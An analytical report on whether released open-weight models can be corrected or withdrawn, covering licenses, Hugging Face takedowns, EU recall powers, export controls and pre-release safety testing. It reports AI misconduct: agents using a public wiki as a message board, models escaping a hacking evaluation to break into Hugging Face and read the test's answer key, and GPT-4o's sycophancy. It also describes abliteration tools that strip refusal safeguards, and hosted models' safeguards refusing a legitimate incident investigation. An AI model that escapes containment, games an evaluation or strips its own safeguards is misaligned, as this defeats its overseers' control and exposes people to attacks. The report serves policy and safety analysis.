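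If the allegation about R1 is true, the six models distilled from it are two steps removed from the American models, and their users have no practical way to learn which faults these models might have inherited. The allegation about Kimi K2 concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI had to correct for sycophancy. Because the two models presumably started from different weights, K2 is unlikely to have picked up much through hidden signals, but it could have learned to flatter from openly flattering answers. Moonshot has published K2's weights, so anything it learned from GPT-4o will remain in use after OpenAI shuts down the last GPT-4o snapshots in January 2027.

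## Can licenses, hosting platforms or the law take old copies out of use?

A developer that can't change a copy may still get someone else to remove it. A license can oblige users to update or delete a model, a hosting site can take down files that other people uploaded, and a government can order a company to stop offering a model. All of these depend on finding whoever has the copy, which is easy if a cloud company has it but nearly impossible if someone keeps the file at home.

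### The license that told users to update

Clause 7 of CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the license of the early Stable Diffusion models, requires users to "undertake reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model." It also reserves the licensor's right to update the model electronically and to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", uses that break the license.

According to the RAIL Initiative, which promotes licenses of this kind, the update duty came from BigScience, the research project behind the language model BLOOM, and was meant for emergencies. If a model failed badly enough to cause unforeseen harm, its users would have to make a reasonable effort to switch to the version that fixed the failure. But the sentence in the license doesn't mention failures, and some people read it as a duty to install every new version at their own expense, even a worse one. A revised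 license, OpenRAIL++-M, dropped the sentence. SK Telecom's *CreativeML Open RAIL-M Guide* lists OpenRAIL++-M as the license for Stable Diffusion 2 and Stable Diffusion XL.

The drafters could have met this objection by limiting the duty to versions that fix a serious fault, but the clause has other weaknesses. It mentions "the Model" but not derivatives, while the license's bans on harmful uses cover both. Someone who publishes a fine-tuned version must pass on the bans but can otherwise choose different terms, so its users may have no duty to update. The right to update a model electronically is also of little use when the model is a file with no connection to the licensor. Because Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion 1.5 without publishing a repaired version, people who still run it can argue that they already have the latest version.

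On paper, the license's bans on harmful uses reach further than any technical correction. The license counts a model as a derivative even if its maker only trained it on the original's outputs, so the ban on exploiting minors, for example, also applies to distilled models. Anyone who passes the model on must include the bans "as an enforceable provision" in their own terms. Mitchell (2023) objected in *Open RAIL M Unclear* that this requires people to make the bans enforceable but not to enforce them, and that the license leaves it unclear who could. If a hobbyist fine-tunes Stable Diffusion and a stranger misuses the result, the stranger's agreement may be with the hobbyist, who probably has neither the money nor the interest to sue.

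The RAIL Initiative advises licensors to talk to the user first, then ask the hosting site to take the model down, and go to court only in exceptional cases. In two of its three invented examples, the violation is easy to spot because someone has published a derivative without the required use restrictions. A licensor has no such way to notice a person running an old model at home. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, acknowledged in 2024 that licenses with rules on use can be hard to enforce.

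### When a license ends

A license could also take a copy out of use by ending the user's permission to run it. Open RAIL-M mostly prevents this, because it grants an "irrevocable" copyright license to everyone who follows its terms. Runway could delete its own repository, but it couldn't cancel the rights of people who had already downloaded the model, including their right to publish mirrors.

Meta's license for Llama and Google's original terms for Gemma are stricter with users who break the rules. The company can end the agreement, and the user then has to delete the model. But a user who has followed the rules can keep the model even if it is faulty.

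Permissive licenses such as MIT and Apache 2.0 don't require users to update, and according to SK Telecom's guide, they don't restrict use either. The MIT license therefore allows someone to keep a model online after its developer has withdrawn it.

Once a model is released, a developer can't easily start requiring users to update, because people who already have the old version got it under the old terms. Stricter terms on the new version may also slow the adoption of a correction. The RAIL Initiative warns that some users may avoid the latest version if a developer moves from a permissive license to one with restrictions.

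### What Hugging Face takes down

A hosting site can delete a file from its own servers without a court order. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models…* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. Yet in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", which all mean that someone has removed the model's safeguards.

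Abliteration removes the internal signal that makes a model refuse requests. It is roughly the reverse of the SDA patch, which strengthens that signal. Abliteration builds on a 2024 discovery by Andrew Arditi and colleagues that a small part of a model's internals can determine whether it refuses. Heretic is a tool for removing safeguards.

The 6,500 models are only about one in 400 of the model repositories Lan and colleagues found on the site in March. The count relies on tags, so it misses untagged models, and it probably includes several compressed copies of the same model. But the tags make these models easy to find, unlike the celebrity models that Civitai's users hid under dull names.

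Some of the models are also very capable. Anthropic reported in September that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safety restrictions.

Hugging Face's policy is hard to apply because it depends on what a model is designed for, and removing the safeguards doesn't establish that purpose. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that the tool turns a model into "an answering machine" and nothing more. He has a point, since safety training also makes models refuse harmless requests, and many people who want an uncensored model have no interest in hacking.

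In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber". The company didn't answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed this model and left similar ones. The uploader, Audnai, still offered an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1 and another abliterated GLM-5.3, which refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in Audnai's own tests. Another uploader advertised a GLM-5.3 derivative as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed it had produced working ransomware.

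If Hugging Face removed the model because of its name, other uploaders can avoid removal by choosing blander names. Removal may still be worthwhile. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip out the safeguards themselves, but he distinguishes that from offering the finished model to everyone.

These prohibitions don't cover an old model with an ordinary behavioral fault. The original DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than its update, but nobody designed it to do harm, and many projects would break if Hugging Face deleted it. A prominent notice on the model's page would be a better remedy, although it wouldn't reach people who never go back to the page.

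People can also share weights without a hosting site. Mistral AI published Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, which lets users download files from one another, so there is no central copy to delete. NTIA still expected legal takedowns to have some effect on large and heavily used models, because these are more likely to run in commercial data centers. By that reasoning, the large WizardLM-2 should be easier to suppress than the small one, which runs on a laptop.

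### Recall under the EU AI Act

The European Commission has a stronger power than any hosting site, because it can act against the developer. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request three kinds of measures from the provider of a general-purpose AI model, where necessary and appropriate:

1. Comply with the Act's basic obligations for such models.
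2. Reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU.
3. Restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission can fine providers that don't comply with such a request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). For Google's parent company, Alphabet, that would be more than €9 billion. The Commission can request measures before it opens proceedings for a fine, according to procedural rules published on EUR-Lex.

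A company can't avoid Article 93 by giving its model away. Springlex's annotated copy of the article, *Article 93 Power to request measures*, includes the definition of making a model available on the market, which covers any supply in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. But a hobbyist who puts up a mirror is probably not engaged in a commercial activity, and Article 93 is addressed to providers, so the Commission would need another law to make a hosting site delete the hobbyist's copy.

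The power has existed in practice only since August 2, 2026. On August 24, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies.

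On September 11, the European Commission first raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents, after OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

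In late November the Commission was still gathering information, and had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that three advocacy groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow these questions with the Act's other measures, up to removing models from the market.

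An Article 93 measure could be very effective for a hosted model, because the developer could close a faulty snapshot to customers in the EU without waiting out its usual notice period. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but advises companies to build their products so that they can switch models by editing a setting. Doing so would also help them adopt ordinary corrections sooner.

It is much less clear what a recall would mean for downloaded weights. *Article 3* of the Act defines recall for AI systems, not for models. It covers "any measure aiming to achieve" a system's return to the provider, its removal from service or the disabling of its use. If the Commission borrowed this definition for models, a developer would have to make a serious attempt but wouldn't necessarily have to succeed. The table shows what such an attempt could involve for each kind of copy.

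| Where the copy is | What the developer could do | Who else would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own servers | Stop serving it in the EU | Nobody |
| A commercial host | Ask the host to stop, or insist if their contract allows it | The host |
| A mirror on a hosting site | Delete its own repository and report the mirror | The site or the uploader |
| A user's disk | Publish a warning and a corrected version | The user |

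The last row describes roughly what a conscientious developer would do without an order. A formal recall would add a public statement from the Commission that the model is dangerous, which would be hard to miss. People who read only that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was "deprecated" had no such warning. Companies that kept using a recalled model would also struggle to justify doing so if it later caused harm.

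The EU may struggle to get even that attempt from a developer that has no business in Europe. *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* (Cerqueira Da Costa, 2026) argues that offshore developers of open models face no meaningful consequences for ignoring the Act, and that regulators can't verify providers' claims about their own compliance. Christoph adds that the unit responsible for the riskiest models is small. A fine based on turnover is a serious threat to Google, but much less of one to a small foreign laboratory that has already published its weights and has no European customers to lose.

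### Shutdown duties in American states

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to build in the ability to promptly shut down training, the models themselves and their derivatives. The requirement would have applied only to models and derivatives that the developer controlled, so it would not have covered a downloaded copy on someone else's computer.

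That limit weakened the bill against old copies, but without it the bill would in effect have banned open weights, since no developer could promise to switch off every downloaded copy. EU lawmakers gave the Commission the power to recall a model but did not define "recall", which left the same difficulty unresolved.

The state laws that followed, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish how they manage serious risks and to report serious incidents. Neither law requires developers to shut down models, or to recall or disable copies that other people hold. The reports could still help indirectly, since those people could learn from them that a model they run has been involved in an incident.

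### Export controls and weights that are already abroad

In 2024, the Biden administration concluded that for the time being it should monitor the risks of open weights rather than restrict the weights themselves. This advice drew on NTIA's concept of marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add to what closed models, other technologies and already published models make possible. Restricting a new model achieves little if people have already downloaded an equally dangerous one.

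NTIA therefore expected restrictions to work best on models that developers had not yet widely released. But it also recognized that the evidence to justify a restriction might appear only after a release. A government that acts before it has that evidence may restrict a model that would have been harmless. NTIA didn't have a solution to this problem, and it is hard to see one.

In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of some advanced closed models but broadly exempted published weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes. The Trump administration began to rescind the rule in May 2025, and the Commerce Department isn't enforcing it. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* says open weights are treated leniently because nobody can contain them after publication.

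In June 2026, a U.S. export control briefly took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from customers. According to Lawfare, it was the first export control the United States had applied to an AI model. The Commerce Department required a license before any foreign person could use either model, even inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time.

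The legal basis for the order is doubtful. A writer for the Harvard Law Review points out that the department has traditionally treated an export as the transfer of something like source code, and has classified cloud computing as a service that the rules don't cover. Someone who chats with Fable 5 never receives its weights. Downloading an open model looks far more like an export in that sense, yet the government has not restricted it.

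According to Lawfare, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 came out under an MIT license the day after the order. The government had shown that it could cut off worldwide access to a hosted model at short notice, but it had no comparable power over GLM-5.2. Foreign customers who lost access to Fable 5 could download GLM-5.2 and keep it.

Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint here is a company or product that many users depend on and that the government can reach. The weights stop being a chokepoint once the developer publishes them.

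### Could a ban reach the companies that host a model?

In 2026, US officials considered several ways to restrict Chinese open models. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) lists proposals to put the models' developers on the Entity List, make companies liable for hosting the models, and impose sanctions. The Entity List names foreign organizations to which Americans may not export certain goods without a license. Listing Moonshot, for example, could make it harder for the company to buy American chips for its next model, but wouldn't remove its Kimi K2 model from anyone's computer. Making hosts liable would affect existing copies more, because the risk of lawsuits would give cloud companies a strong reason to stop running them.

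Technology companies opposed broad restrictions, and they seem to have been persuasive. The administration set up a voluntary safety review for advanced models, which apparently excludes open weights. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) traces the exclusion partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models, and it has since bought Hugging Face, so its interests may also affect how strictly Hugging Face polices those models. The government has not published its review framework, and in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…* (Conner, 2026).

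MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models but wants the government to outlaw any model, open or closed, that fails a safety assessment. Critics often object that a ban on published weights would stop only law-abiding Americans, because copies spread around the world within minutes. MacCarthy answers that most people get weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all four companies are subject to US law. Even if some copies survived, a ban could work as laws against child abuse images have, by driving them off ordinary websites without eliminating them.

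This is a good argument about businesses. A company that runs a large model on rented servers would have to stop, and few would risk prosecution to keep an old model. But a ban on hosting would cover fewer people than the law on abuse images, which makes possession a crime and so binds everyone who has a copy. If the ban covered only hosts, somebody who downloaded a model last year could go on running it at home.

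Hosts in other countries could also keep offering a banned model. GitLink, the Chinese site that still had a copy of Stanford's Alpaca repository in April, wouldn't have to follow an American ban. MacCarthy considers this the real enforcement problem and hopes that the United States and China will cooperate on it, as they already do against child abuse networks. They may do so for a model that helps people make biological weapons, but it seems unlikely for one that flatters its users.

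Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also proposes relying on the companies that provide access to models, but as an alternative to export controls, which it describes as costly and ineffective. Under a ban, a security team that relies on an open model to find flaws in its own software would lose it, while attackers kept their copies. This is a reason to reserve bans for the most dangerous models, but a weaker objection to asking hosts to replace a faulty version with a corrected one, because the security team would still have a model to use.

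American courts might also limit what the government can order. It is unclear whether model weights count as speech under the US Constitution, according to *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026). If they do, a developer or hosting site could challenge a takedown order as censorship, and the published weights would probably keep spreading while the courts decided.

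## If release cannot be undone, what has to happen before it?

Licenses, takedowns and laws rarely remove a model from the disks of people who have downloaded it, so a developer's last dependable chance to correct an open-weight model is before release. A company that hosts its model can keep testing and repairing it after release, but a company that publishes weights has to do as much of that work as it can in advance. Microsoft missed a test before releasing WizardLM-2, and by the time it noticed, people had copies that it could not change, whatever the test showed.

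The developer also has to plan for other people modifying the weights. A safeguard helps little if someone can remove it the same day the model is released and share the result. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, technical researchers rated the available measures, giving what they called their best guesses. They considered two especially important. Choosing the training data carefully lowers the risk of a release, and full-access audits, in which testers can alter the weights, measure that risk.

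### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Safety training mostly teaches a model not to use knowledge it still has, so a little retraining can get the model to use it again. Filtering the training data is meant to stop the model from learning that knowledge at all.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. Their filter had two steps:

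1. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". About 92% of the documents passed and stayed in the training data.
2. A small classifier read the rest and decided which ones to remove.

The filter used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged. Those documents made up 8.4% of the main training data and included a lot of harmless science.

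O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. The questions needed fixing first, because always picking the longest answer scored 46%, when guessing should score 25%. On a harder version, in which the model never saw the choices side by side, the filtered models did about as well as chance. They lost no measurable ability in other subjects.

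The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models remained substantially resistant after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier defenses could withstand. Retraining on harmless Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading defense that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of dangerous topics. This is encouraging for derivatives, because most people who fine-tune a model mean no harm.

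Filtering can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the test included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood both retraining and a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could also read it without the model's help.

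The models were also about a hundred times smaller than GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion weights. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering. A developer may also not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and would then have to start again.

OpenAI had less encouraging results with its open model gpt-oss. The company reused the filters from GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general abilities and no such cut, and found that the two did about equally well on biology. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because a model trained on half the material about a subject may still learn most of the subject.

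Filtering does much less to prevent ordinary behavioral faults. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that it can keep knowledge of whole scientific fields out of a model but doesn't durably remove simpler tendencies such as toxicity. It probably wouldn't have prevented GPT-4o's sycophancy or Gemma's false claims that senators had committed crimes. Hacking knowledge is also hard to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same information.

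### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

Other researchers try to make a finished model hard to retrain for harm, and they often report that their defenses withstand thousands of training steps. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defenses last only several hundred steps when other teams attack them, and the more resistant ones tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The UK AI Security Institute says that people can undo current methods in minutes.

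O'Brien and colleagues also tried training their models on false documents about dangerous biology, hoping that false information would be harder to overcome than missing information. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. They suspect the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

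Even a much stronger defense might be cheap to break. The attack that the filtered models resisted took about 17 hours on two data-center GPUs, which almost any organization could afford. Getting suitable data may be harder, but Casper and colleagues say nobody knows how much of an obstacle that is. The defense also has to stop the most skilled attacker, because one team that succeeds can publish its altered model for everyone else to use.

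### Testing the model an attacker would make

A developer that can't prevent others from retraining its model can at least retrain it before release and examine the result. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, its first open language model since before ChatGPT. OpenAI had planned to release the model in July 2025, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release without giving a new date, according to VentureBeat's *Chinese startup Z.ai launches powerful open source GLM-4.5 model family*. The model came out in early August, along with the study by Wallace and colleagues.

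They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget but could not build such a model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they trained the model to stop refusing, which reduced its general ability only slightly. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

A developer should test altered versions of a model as well as the version it plans to publish. On one biology test, the public version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while an altered version outscored human experts. The altered version still scored below the experts on other tests, such as finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

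OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" risk level, the point at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests but did worse on the rest and in cybersecurity. OpenAI also compared it with models people could already download. In tests by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it scored three to five points above DeepSeek's R1-0528. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models, a finding that contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead.

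The added ability may be even smaller than those points suggest, because OpenAI didn't retrain its competitors' models in the same way. But the study shows only what OpenAI could get gpt-oss to do in 2025, and people can try better methods on the same weights years later.

When Casper and colleagues wrote their survey, they knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported this kind of test before release. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, has since run one on its Inkling models. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* says that versions trained to comply with harmful requests gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open models. Four outside organizations also tested Inkling before release, and one looked at how it treats vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide. That test is closer to the faults that OpenAI had to correct in GPT-4o after its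 release. A developer that runs such a test before release can still change the model before anyone downloads it.

### Opening a model in stages

Staged access keeps a model correctable for longer. A developer might first host it for a few trusted users, then sell access to everyone, and publish the weights last. Until that last step, the developer can give every user a corrected model.

Thinking Machines suggests letting people fine-tune the model on the developer's computers before they can download it. The company sells such a service and would benefit from this, but the idea is sensible. The developer would learn how customers change the model while it could still close their accounts. It would probably learn more about accidental damage than about planned attacks, because a patient attacker can wait for the weights.

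Z.AI used staged access for GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find security flaws. The model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. On August 14, 2026, Z.AI announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model under controlled conditions. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged it would have no control over the model once the weights were released. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, said this was the first time, to his knowledge, that a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying weights.

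The delay gave defenders a head start. Z.AI published a list of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects. But two weeks is very little time for the owners of affected computers to install repairs, as the slow spread of the Log4j fix suggests. By early October, people were also sharing versions of GLM-5.3 without its safeguards, which the delay had not prevented.

### How much wider the safety margin should be

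The risk framework that Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI presents GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Tse and colleagues argue there that a developer should treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, for three reasons:

- A provider that hosts a model can block some misuse with filters and account checks. An open model has no such protection, so more of its dangerous ability turns into actual risk.
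- Published weights reach every kind of user at once. The developer can't admit hospitals and exclude criminals.
- The relevant capability is the most that a well-funded team could get out of the weights, which may be far more than the published version shows. Research cited in the framework found that this gap widens as models get larger.

The framework's thresholds are qualitative. Red lines are unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines are early warnings that call for stronger precautions. Both come from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and they cover dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and mass manipulation. To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, the developer weighs its capabilities, its likely users and the settings they will run it in against society's ability to cope. The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

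| Zone | Risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after others alter the model | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with precautions | Restrict access or open it in stages |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release |

A model can also move into the red zone after release, for example if someone finds a new way to misuse it. The framework then leaves the response to hosting sites, other companies and governments.

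The reasons for a wider margin are convincing, but the framework gives no numbers for how wide it should be. Tse and colleagues accept that two developers could apply it honestly to the same model and reach opposite decisions. A developer that wants to publish can also easily persuade itself that a model is green. The test of society's ability to cope has another problem, because a country with strong cyber defenses may be ready for a model that would do serious damage in another, and the weights reach both on the same day.

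### Should irreversibility delay a release?

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that a release is permanent, but they draw different conclusions. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that developers should publish weights only when there is credible evidence that they can control the risks. Some people would make this a legal requirement. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel also argue that the lack of a catastrophe so far is poor evidence of safety, because the first clear sign of danger may come from a model that people have already copied. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, published by their organization, the Centre for Future Generations, suggests that some future weights might be released only to verified users.

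Opponents of delay answer that a permanent release does little harm if it adds little to what people can already do. OpenAI used this reasoning for gpt-oss, and Thinking Machines used it for Inkling.

A calculation with invented numbers shows when each argument is stronger. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of a serious fault. One more month of testing would catch half of such faults, but users would lose a month of benefits worth 3 units. The fault does 100 units of harm a month if the danger is new, but only 5 if people can already get the same dangerous help elsewhere. A host can fix the fault within a month, but in an open model it continues to do harm for a year.

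| Model | Harm per month from a fault | Months it lasts | Expected harm | Harm prevented by testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 100 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Open, with a new danger | 100 | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| Open, with a danger available elsewhere | 5 | 12 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The extra month is worth the loss of 3 only for the open model with a new danger. Permanence therefore justifies a delay if the release would add a serious danger and testing has a good chance of finding it. It doesn't justify testing forever, because each further month will probably find less.

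If the other numbers stayed the same but the chance of a fault were 10%, the expected harm would still be about 63 after a test that found nothing. A year of using the model would be worth only 36, so the developer should not publish the weights.

In practice, people struggle most to agree on how much danger a model adds. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that American and British government institutes tested Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 on 41 ExploitBench tasks in July 2026. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on 20 tasks on average. That suggested open models were still far behind. But in August, Z.AI's own tests gave GLM-5.3 an ExploitBench score of 54.4%, against 32.2% for Kimi K3. A reassuring comparison can be out of date within weeks, and a release based on it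 cannot be undone.

Three days after Z.AI's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with leading cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The warning also served OpenAI's business, which sells access to closed models that compete with GLM-5.3.

Comparing each model only with its predecessors can also hide a large total increase. Suppose 100 points on some test marks a serious danger, and the best open model scores 80. If six developers in turn publish models that each score four points higher than the last, each can fairly call its own contribution small, but the sixth model scores 104. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend as well. OpenAI protected well against this mistake by using a fixed risk level as well as comparing its model with other open models.

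### Can outsiders repair what the developer missed?

Supporters of open weights also argue that more people can find and fix a model's faults. For example, Thinking Machines credits open weights with the discovery that refusals depend heavily on a single internal signal. But that discovery also led to abliteration, so what outsiders find can help people remove safeguards as well as improve them.

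Repairs also spread less easily than discoveries. An outsider's corrected version is as hard to get to existing users as a developer's. Openness makes a good fix more likely to exist, which helps careful users, but it doesn't get the fix to everyone else.

### What Hugging Face needed in July 2026

Another argument for open weights is that nobody can take them away from a user who depends on them. The best-known example is an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI agent got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend.

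The security team wanted to use AI models to work out what the attacker had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried commercial models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran Z.AI's open model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

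Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that open models let the team work "without asking anyone's permission". *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) also quotes David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, who concluded that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform freely. Hugging Face was more careful, writing that the episode was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised companies to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack.

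The case is good evidence that defenders benefit from a model whose provider can't block them, especially because Hugging Face was handling an emergency and had no time to negotiate. The company's business depends on open models, but it had little reason to invent the refusals, which are consistent with how a provider's filters work.

It is weaker evidence that weights must be public. OpenAI and Anthropic let registered organizations use their most capable models for security work, so a defender who had registered beforehand might have avoided the block. The log would still have gone to another company. A private copy on Hugging Face's own computers, like the Gemini models Google sells for closed networks, could have kept the log in-house too, if the model's built-in refusals had allowed the work. Such products are probably too expensive for many small organizations, which can download GLM-5.2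 for free.

Nobody had tried to take a model away from Hugging Face, either. The US order that cut off Fable 5 in June is a better example of why customers might want access that can't be revoked. The two events make a reasonable case for keeping some capable open models available, but they don't show that developers should publish each new model at once. The team needed help reading a log, and GLM-5.2, which was about a month old, did that well. The team didn't need the much stronger attack skills of GLM-5.3, so delaying that model longer wouldn't have hindered this investigation.

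The attack also turned out to come from OpenAI's own models, whose weights were unpublished, and not from someone misusing an open model. OpenAI (2026) described the intrusion as a security incident during a model evaluation. The models had escaped a test of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face, where they read the test's answer key. A developer can switch off and correct a closed model afterwards, but it still needs good precautions before running one.
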